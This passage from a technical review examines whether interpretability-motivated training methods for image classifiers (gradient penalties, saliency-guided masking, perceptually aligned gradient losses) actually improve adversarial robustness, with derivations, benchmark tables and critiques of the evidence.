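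Some evidence also suggests that a model's interpretability is generally unrelated to its performance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well 377 people could understand features extracted from six vision models with sparse autoencoders. The interpretability of a model's features did not correlate with its performance on any benchmark in the study. The study did not measure robustness, so it is only indirect evidence about PixMix.

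### What later methods kept

Researchers who built on PixMix have mostly kept the blending and dropped the feature visualisations. IPMix uses fractals by default. *DiffuseMix* (2024) combines fractals with images from a diffusion model. In its experiments, blending fractals into ordinary training improved accuracy on three of four datasets, but adding them to other augmentation methods lowered it substantially.

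The reasons for dropping visualisations are partly practical. Matsuo and colleagues point out that making them requires several trained networks, which is expensive and limits how many visualisations are available. Copyright may prevent commercial use of fractals by human artists. Formulas for fractals or moiré patterns avoid these problems and can produce as many pictures as a developer wants.

S²-FracMix, a more recent example from Islam and colleagues (2026), takes patches from the visually prominent parts of a photograph, blends each one with a fractal at 20% strength, and mixes the patches back into the same photograph. On the CIFAR-100 measures from the PixMix paper, Islam and colleagues report a corruption error of 27.8%, a calibration error of 7.1% and an OOD AUROC of 90.4%, all slightly better than PixMix. The network still misclassified 89.2% of pictures attacked with PGD.

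Islam and colleagues describe the method as guided by saliency. Their saliency map comes from an older technique that detects unusual regions in the image without using the classifier, so it contains no information about what the network has learned and does not reintroduce an interpretability signal.

Using the map to decide where to put the fractals also adds little accuracy. On a dataset of car photographs, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 92.8% with fractals in the prominent regions, and to 92.3% with fractals over the whole image. Increasing the number of fractals from 100 to 500 made almost no difference. Islam and colleagues suggest that the fractals act as structured noise. *InstructMixup* (2026) likewise attributes the success of fractal mixing to the statistics of self-similar textures.

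Methods without fractals or feature visualisations also perform well. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) lists NoisyMix as the top method for corruption robustness on RobustBench's CIFAR leaderboards. NoisyMix combines AugMix with blending and noise inside the network, and penalises the network for giving different predictions on different versions of the same photograph.

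## Penalising large input gradients

Unlike PixMix, which changes the training pictures, a gradient penalty changes the loss by adding a term that grows with the size of the input gradient. This has worked much better than PixMix against attacks. On ImageNet, a penalised network has come within five percentage points of adversarial training under AutoAttack. It is less clear that this success is due to interpretability, because a short calculation gives the same penalty without treating the gradient as an explanation.

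### Deriving the penalty

Let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the input gradient of the loss. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of the two:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

An attacker under an L-infinity limit can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice is $\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, which is exactly the FGSM perturbation. Each input value then adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the loss, so

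$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = L(x) + \epsilon \|g\|_1$$

The sum $\|g\|_1$ is called the L1 norm of the gradient.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to each one has size 0.01. Changing one value by 8/255 raises the loss by only 0.0003, but changing every value by that amount, each in whichever direction increases the loss, raises it by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 84% would then give it 32%. If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.017. This is presumably why Goodfellow and colleagues gained almost nothing from training on random noise of the same size.

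Training can therefore limit the damage by minimising $L + \lambda \|g\|_1$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is nearly the same as training on FGSM examples. If half of the training loss comes from clean pictures and half from FGSM versions of them, the average is $L + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$ to first order, which is the penalised loss with $\lambda = \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$. The penalty doesn't require any perturbed pictures.

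Other restraints on the attacker lead to other penalties. Let $h(\delta)$ be the cost that the attacker pays for a perturbation, which for a hard limit is zero inside the limit and infinite outside. The penalty is then

$$h^*(g) = \max_\delta \Big\{ \sum_i g_i\delta_i - h(\delta) \Big\}$$

which mathematicians call the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. Gong, Dou and Farnia, in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this duality to work out which kind of adversarial training will give saliency maps a chosen structure.

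| Restraint on the attacker | Penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Each value changes by at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm |
| The whole change has an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the L2 norm |
| The change to each patch of pixels has an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's L2 lengths over the patches |
| No limit, but a cost of $\|\delta\|_2^2 / 2c$ | $\tfrac{c}{2}$ times the squared L2 norm |

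An L1 penalty tends to push many individual derivatives towards zero, and the patch penalty does this to whole patches. The squared penalty in the last row is the oldest version. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive it by assuming an attacker who can make a change of any size but is penalised more for larger ones.

For very small perturbations, experimental results match this theory well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small CIFAR-10 network and attacked them with PGD perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual limit. L1 penalties, L2 penalties, FGSM training and PGD training all gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability.

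### Where the approximation fails

The calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole perturbation. If it did, no attack, including PGD, could be stronger than FGSM. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) shows that ordinary networks are far from meeting this assumption. With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, a CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD with twenty steps. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the approximation had become fairly good.

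What the calculation mainly leaves out is curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add the second-order term $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. Under this better approximation, the smallest perturbation that fools the network has an L2 length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right)$$

Here $c$ is how much the loss must rise before the network makes a mistake, and $\nu$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Take $c = 1$ and a gradient of length 0.5. With almost no curvature, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 2. With a curvature of 4, the bound falls to 0.59, and removing the gradient would only raise it to 0.71. A penalty therefore achieves little if it shrinks the gradient at the training picture but leaves the loss sharply curved around it.

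The value of $c$ matters too, since dividing all the logits by a constant can shrink the gradient without moving any adversarial examples further away.

The penalty also generalises poorly, since the trainer can only apply it to training pictures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, gradient norms fell on training pictures but rose on test pictures. Larger pictures make it even harder to keep gradients small. In a freshly initialised network, the typical derivative shrinks with the square root of the number of input values, but the L1 norm includes one derivative for each input value, so it grows with the square root of the input size. Going from CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels to the 224 by 224 commonly used for ImageNet multiplies the norm by seven. The researchers saw the same growth in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, although strong regularisation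 eventually removed it.

### From double backpropagation to simpler explanations

Drucker and LeCun introduced the squared penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data, reasoning that a slight change to an input should not change the loss much. They called the method double backpropagation because it uses two backward passes. The first finds the input gradient, and the second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights so that training can reduce it.

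Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived the method as a defence and gave it a new interpretation. Raw input gradients usually look noisy, and other researchers had developed ways to smooth saliency maps after training. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that the noise was a real fault in the network. If a prediction reacts to tiny changes in background pixels, a smoothed map hides this from the user. They therefore trained networks to have simpler gradients, expecting these networks to be easier to understand and harder to fool. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes the added term as a quadratic penalty on the saliency map.

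Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, greyscale house numbers from SVHN, and notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. They compared it with FGSM training and with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. The attacks were FGSM and a targeted version that pushes the prediction towards a chosen wrong class. They tested each network against attacks computed from its own gradients (white-box attacks) and attacks computed for the other networks (transferred attacks).

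The penalised networks resisted transferred attacks well. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to an epsilon of 0.3, the size used in training, and the penalty was generally better above that. White-box attacks still worked, although according to Ross's thesis the penalised networks generally resisted them better than undefended networks did, while losing accuracy faster than adversarially trained ones. The white-box result matters more, because robustness depends on the strongest attack available. The penalty's weight was also chosen using transferred attacks, which probably made the penalty look better on that test.

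Defensively distilled networks looked robust to FGSM on MNIST and notMNIST because their gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which left the pictures unchanged. Adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled them. In contrast, attacks on the penalised networks produced examples that fooled all the other networks as well, so the penalised networks' gradients still pointed towards real adversarial examples. This is evidence against gradient masking in the penalised networks, though white-box FGSM is too weak an attack to show how robust they were.

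Successful attacks on penalised networks also looked more like real changes of class. In a pilot study, 11 people each saw 30 attacked pictures and gave the two most plausible labels for each. The attacks used iterated targeted FGSM on SVHN and JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, on MNIST.

| Result | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
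| MNIST: people fooled | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: people fooled | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

People counted as fooled if they thought the attacker's target was the best label. A mistake counted as reasonable if they found the target plausible or could not recognise the picture at all. When an attack changes a picture of a 1 so that people read it as a 7, the network is hardly wrong to label it a 7, so accuracy on the original labels understates how reasonable the network's predictions are.

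But the evidence is weak. The differences in unreasonable mistakes between ordinary and penalised networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also left out adversarially trained networks, so it cannot show that the penalty produces more understandable mistakes than the standard defence.

### Making the penalty work on ImageNet

For several years, the penalty seemed too weak for large datasets. Finlay and Oberman made it cheaper by replacing double backpropagation with a finite difference. They move the picture a short distance $h$ along the gradient's direction $d$ and penalise the squared slope:

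$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Because this slope is measured over a nonzero distance, the penalty also discourages some curvature. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the better of the two penalised networks was 41.3% accurate against the strongest of four attacks on each picture, while adversarial training reached 54.0%. The penalised network was more accurate on clean pictures, at 91.0% compared with 83.7%. On ImageNet at the same limit, the most strongly penalised network left the right class out of its top five predictions for 95.9% of pictures.

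Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results from almost the same penalty. They took an already trained Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier that divides a picture into patches, and trained it for another 100 epochs to minimise

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|g\|_1$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 4/255, the usual L-infinity limit on ImageNet. Dividing by $\sigma = 0.225$ converts this limit to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. The network saw no adversarial examples during this training.

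| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training (three PGD steps) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty thus achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. Increasing its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. The penalty falls further behind adversarial training as perturbations grow, as one would expect from a first-order method, but under 100-step PGD the gap stayed below ten points for perturbations up to 32/255.

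Because the penalty acts directly on the gradient, the researchers also checked for gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalised network had 63.6% accuracy on PGD examples made for the adversarially trained network, and 54% on PGD examples made using its own gradients. If masking were responsible for the robustness, the transferred examples would probably have lowered accuracy more than the direct ones. These checks are not conclusive, but together they make it likely that the robustness is real.

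The remaining gap seems to come from the higher-order terms omitted from the derivation. On clean pictures, the average gradient had the same L2 length (0.31) in both robust networks. As the researchers moved a picture in the direction of an attack, the gradient and the loss both grew faster in the penalised network.

The derivation also predicts that FGSM training should do about as well as the penalty, and for a while it did. After 43 epochs, a Swin Transformer trained on FGSM examples was only 0.8 points behind the penalised one under PGD with ten steps. Its robustness then collapsed, and at epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.8% under PGD with 100 steps. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and whether it occurs depends strongly on epsilon. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM-trained networks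 had 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 2/255, 61.6% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The penalised Swin Transformer did not collapse, so the penalty's main advantage over one-step adversarial training may be stability.

The penalty also worked on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, with 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for three-step adversarial training. However, a modified version of FGSM training in *Catastrophic Overfitting* reached 42.4% under AutoAttack and 79.8% clean accuracy. That network was larger, so the results are only roughly comparable, but since the penalty takes little compute, low-compute adversarial training seems a fairer baseline than the three-step version.

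### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success largely to the network's activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. Many older networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Swin Transformers use GeLU, which has a similar shape but a slope that changes gradually.

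A single neuron shows why the choice of activation function matters. With ReLU, its output is $\max(0, wx + b)$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $w$ when the neuron is active and zero otherwise, so the squared derivative is either $w^2$ or zero. A slight change to $b$ almost never alters this value, so gradient descent on the penalty never adjusts $b$, even though $b$ helps determine whether the neuron is active. With a smooth activation, the derivative varies with $b$, so gradient descent on the penalty can adjust $b$.

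To measure the effect, the researchers took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or with SiLU (another smooth function), and fine-tuned each version briefly. They then trained all versions in the same way for 50 epochs:

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
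|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 59.46% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 59.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 60.58% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only one point with adversarial training. The clean accuracy of the penalised ReLU network also collapsed, so its 6.82% mostly reflects a network that failed to train. The penalty can work with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman used it to train ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Their finite difference may have helped, because a finite step can cross the points where the slope jumps. Even smooth networks needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, which may also help explain why earlier attempts had disappointing results.

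*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on test images declines as training continues.

### Training with the least salient pixels masked

Saliency-guided training uses the gradient differently. Ismail and colleagues introduced it to produce cleaner saliency maps, and Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether it also makes networks robust. For each training picture, the trainer:

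1. computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel;
2. replaces a set share of the pixels, those with the lowest gradients, with random values;
3. trains on the original picture, with a penalty if the network's predictions differ between the original and the masked version.

The network learns to ignore pixels that already had little influence on it. On MNIST with an epsilon of 0.25, masking 30% of the pixels raised accuracy under FGSM from 27.9% to 51.8%. On CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 0.025, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. Guesmi and colleagues also developed a version that masks adversarial examples instead of clean images. Under PGD on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.2, this version kept 55.7% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for plain saliency-guided training and 16.4% for ordinary training.

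These gains are hard to trust. All three attacks in the tests were FGSM or iterated versions of it, so they depend on the gradient that the training method manipulates. The tests did not include AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. The baseline, FGSM training, was also weak. It scored 8.3% in the same MNIST test, half the score of ordinary training with no defence, possibly because of catastrophic overfitting. A proper baseline would use PGD. Guesmi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study by Karkehabadi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about whether interpretability and robustness go together.

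Guesmi and colleagues did not compare their method with masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels. This replacement test would be easy to run. Random masking might produce much of the gain, because it also trains a network not to rely too much on any one pixel.

Stricter attacks are feasible for methods of this kind. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) evaluates another saliency-based method with AutoAttack at four perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, and lets the attacker change any pixel, salient or not.

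### Whether the explanation does any of the work

Ross and Doshi-Velez began with a hypothesis about explanations, and it led them to a defence that later worked on ImageNet. In that sense interpretability contributed an idea. But the penalty itself contains very little information about the explanation. It depends only on the gradient's overall size, so it treats a pixel on the object and a pixel in the background alike. If two saliency maps have the same norm, one can be a clear outline and the other noise, and the penalty will be the same. (Penalties based on human masks, which shrink the gradient only where a person has marked the pixels as irrelevant, do use such information.)

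Methods that reduce a network's sensitivity without simplifying any explanation can also make it more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised changes in the gradient around each image, which limits curvature. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises a compact approximation of how the network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs. This improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 1–2%. Both results suggest that smoothness matters more for robustness than a simple saliency map does.

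It isn't certain that the penalty makes saliency maps clearer. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged by eye that penalised networks had more understandable gradients than FGSM-trained ones. Gong and colleagues found the opposite on ten ImageNet classes, where adversarial training produced structured maps and a direct penalty did not. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between saliency maps and the edges in a picture, which was −0.45 for ordinary training and +0.56 for both the gradient penalty and adversarial training. Most likely, successful training for smoothness, by either method, gives both robustness and clearer maps, so the clearer maps need not cause the robustness.

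Some papers also use "robustness" to mean the stability of saliency maps. Gong and colleagues tested whether a map stays the same when an attacker changes the picture to disturb the map, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares methods for the same purpose. A network could have very stable maps and still be easy to push into a wrong prediction.

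Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, report that a penalty related to the gradient's size improved both explanations and predictions under attack. Their summary score covers perturbations of every size, which favours networks that withstand large ones. On CIFAR-10, their network outperformed an adversarially trained one only when perturbations had an L2 length above about 0.72, well beyond the usual limit of 0.5. Its accuracy on clean images was 68.4%, against 90.9% for the other network. They tested robustness only with gradient-based attacks.

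A better test of the interpretability signal would change what the gradient looks like without changing its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried this, using a penalty that aligns the gradient with the edges in the image.

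## Training gradients to look like images

A gradient penalty depends only on the length of the input gradient. Other researchers have instead trained the gradient's direction, so that the gradient resembles part of an image. The idea comes from perceptually aligned gradients, which are input gradients that look to people like features of the class in question. There is strong evidence that networks trained to resist attacks usually have such gradients, but it doesn't follow that training a network to have them will make it resist attacks. Experiments with such training have nonetheless found large gains in robustness, though it is hard to tell whether the alignment caused them.

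### Robust networks have recognisable gradients

As Ganz and colleagues recount, Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlight features that people recognise, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. The usual test is to run a targeted attack with a very large epsilon. Pushing a photograph towards another class adds visible features of that class if the network is robust, but only something like static if it is an ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues also got recognisable feature visualisations from robust networks, which is another sign of the same property.

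Networks can also acquire such gradients without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, who coined the term "perceptually-aligned gradients", also found them after randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) builds partly on this result and reports the same alignment in networks trained with a gradient penalty. Alignment therefore seems to accompany robustness in general.

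The saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are often sparse too, meaning that a few pixels account for most of the gradient. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured this sparsity with the Gini index, which is zero when all pixels matter equally and close to one when a few dominate. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68.

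Sparsity has a simpler explanation than alignment. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, analyse networks with one hidden layer and two classes, using a variant of adversarial training with weight decay. Several different classifiers may achieve the lowest possible loss. As the dataset and the network grow and epsilon shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects from among these a classifier $f$ that minimises

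$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]$ measures the complexity of the classifier and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The L1 norm appears because the attacker is under an L-infinity limit, by the same duality that gives the L1 gradient penalty, and it tends to push individual derivatives to zero. An L2 limit would give an L2 norm, which has no such tendency. In line with this, Lunk and colleagues found that L-infinity training made the gradients of a ResNet-18 sparser and L2 training did not.

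However, Srinivas and colleagues found aligned gradients after L2 adversarial training. So sparsity probably reflects which attacks the trainer chose and is not a good measure of whether a network has learned features that people would recognise.

### Why robustness makes gradients look like images

Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and they treat this part as a curved surface, or manifold. A small change along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, for example by slightly lengthening a dog's ear. A change off the manifold adds something like noise. At each image, the gradient $g$ of a class score splits into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it.

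Suppose that someone adds very weak Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The score changes by about $g \cdot u$, and the average of its square is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, the average is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

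The left side is small when the network is much less sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise in general. The right side is small when the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, in which case the gradient should look like a plausible change to an image. For weak noise, these two conditions are equivalent.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that training for robustness reduces off-manifold sensitivity in particular, even though gradient penalties and attackers treat on-manifold and off-manifold directions alike. A squared gradient penalty splits into $\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. A classifier needs some on-manifold gradient to tell cats from dogs, but it doesn't need any off-manifold gradient to classify the training images, so training can shrink the off-manifold term without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that this isn't a rigorous proof for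 real networks.

Their experiments support it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several regularisation methods, each at many strengths, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder. To measure alignment, they compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, using a similarity score designed to match human judgement. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell, on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, and alignment rose. With still more regularisation, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and then accuracy dropped steeply and alignment declined.

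Alignment therefore peaks at an intermediate level of robustness, so it is a poor measure of robustness. A network beyond the peak is less sensitive to perturbations than one at the peak, but its gradients look less like images. The equation also describes only proportions, not the gradient's size. A gradient can lie entirely along the manifold and still be steep enough for an attacker to follow.

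### Training for alignment directly

Ganz and colleagues set out to test whether alignment produces robustness. They could not use adversarial training to create the alignment, because the argument would then be circular. Instead, they trained on unmodified pictures with the loss

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{K} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_c(x),\, g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $g(x,c)$ is a target showing how image $x$ should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It does not depend on the length of either, so the loss does not explicitly penalize the gradient's norm.

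Nobody knows the correct targets, so the researchers tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the picture towards a representative $r_c$ of the class, so $g(x,c) = r_c - x$:

- **One image:** $r_c$ is an arbitrary training picture of class $c$, the same one for every $x$.
- **Class mean:** $r_c$ is the average of all training pictures of class $c$.
- **Nearest neighbour:** $r_c$ is the picture closest to $x$, pixel by pixel, in a limited sample from class $c$.

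The last kind of target comes from a diffusion model. Such a model generates pictures by gradually removing noise, and at each step it estimates a score, which is the direction in pixel space that makes a noisy picture $x_t$ more probable. A model can estimate this score for pictures in general or for one class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is

$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

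The left side is the change that most increases the probability of class $c$. Ganz and colleagues chose an intermediate noise level because too little noise makes the two scores almost identical, and too much makes their difference mostly unrelated to the original image.

They tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both under AutoAttack at the usual limits of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity:

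| Training | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: L2 | ResNet-18: L-infinity | Transformer: clean | Transformer: L2 | Transformer: L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
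| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

With diffusion targets, the ResNet-18 went from no robustness to 55.39% accuracy under L2 attacks and 23.97% under L-infinity attacks, while its clean accuracy fell by 15 points. Ganz and colleagues call this comparable to adversarial training. That is fair for L2 attacks, but the network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks did better on all three measures. Under L2 attacks of twice the usual size, the network trained with the alignment loss kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 25.26% and 18.81% for the adversarially trained networks.

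The transformer results look more impressive, since diffusion targets beat adversarial training by 18 points under L2 attacks. Part of the reason is that adversarial training works badly for transformers trained from scratch on a dataset this small. The same thing happened on STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures:

| Training (ResNet-18) | STL: clean | STL: L2 | STL: L-infinity | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: L2 | CIFAR-100: L-infinity |
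|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.60% | 0% | 0% | 74.36% | 0% | 0% |
| Class mean | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% | 58.89% | 19.94% | 2.78% |
| Diffusion model | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% | 52.92% | 26.31% | 14.63% |

The L-infinity limit was 4/255 on STL and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. On STL, even the class means did much better than adversarial training, so alignment may be most useful when data are scarce. The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, diffusion targets gave 25.21% under L2 attacks and 5.50% under L-infinity attacks.

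Ganz and colleagues also added the loss to TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, on a larger CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under the L-infinity attacks used in training and from 57.41% to 62.66% under L2 attacks. Clean accuracy also rose slightly.

### What the targets teach

These experiments show that training on the targets makes a network more robust. It is harder to show that the resemblance to human perception is responsible. Ganz and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ made the gradients clearer and the network more robust, but it also strengthens the regularisation, so both effects would appear even if neither caused the other.

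The crude targets are more informative. Subtracting a photograph of a car from an arbitrary picture of a horse leaves a double image, which is a poor guide to how the photograph should change to look like a horse. Yet on the ResNet-18, this kind of target gave 84% of the L2 robustness and 56% of the L-infinity robustness that the diffusion targets gave. A useful further test would be to replace the pictures with a fixed image of random noise for each class. If that worked nearly as well, the gain could have little to do with perception.

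There is a simple reason why crude targets might help. The function $-\tfrac12\|x - r_c\|^2$ has exactly the gradient $r_c - x$, so a network with these functions as its logits would satisfy the alignment loss perfectly. It would assign each picture to the class with the nearest representative. Expanding the square gives

$$z_c(x) = r_c \cdot x - \tfrac12\|r_c\|^2 - \tfrac12\|x\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The rest is linear in $x$, so when the representatives are fixed, the difference between any two logits has no curvature. A linear classifier is not very accurate on CIFAR-10, so the cross-entropy term pushes the network towards a more complicated function. But the targets probably make that function smoother, and smoothness is known to help.

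Ganz and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which alignment clearly causes the robustness. Two classes form alternating clusters along a straight line. An ordinary network classified every point correctly but got 0% under a PGD attack, because its decision boundary ran close to the line and a small sideways step crossed it. Training with nearest-neighbour targets raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%. A point and its neighbour both lie on the line, so the target always points along it, and training removes the sideways gradient. Attacks along the line fail because adjacent clusters are about 45 units apart and the attacker can move a point by only 15. Alignment therefore gives robustness here because the classes are far apart on the manifold, but nobody knows how far apart classes of photographs are.

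Diffusion targets raise a further problem because they introduce a second network that has learned what each class looks like, and the transformer most likely learned something about the classes from it. Training for robustness normally lowers clean accuracy, but with diffusion targets the transformer's clean accuracy rose from 80.51% to 85.75%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the loss acts as a helpful regulariser on a small dataset. However, the cruder targets also regularise the network, and with them clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

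The difference between the two scores is the gradient of a classifier implicit in the diffusion model, so training a network to match it is a form of distillation. That classifier works on noisy images and can't depend on faint patterns that noise would wipe out. A network that imitates it may inherit some of this insensitivity, whether or not the gradients look meaningful to people. A fairer comparison would also give adversarial training access to the diffusion model, for instance by adding generated images to its training set.

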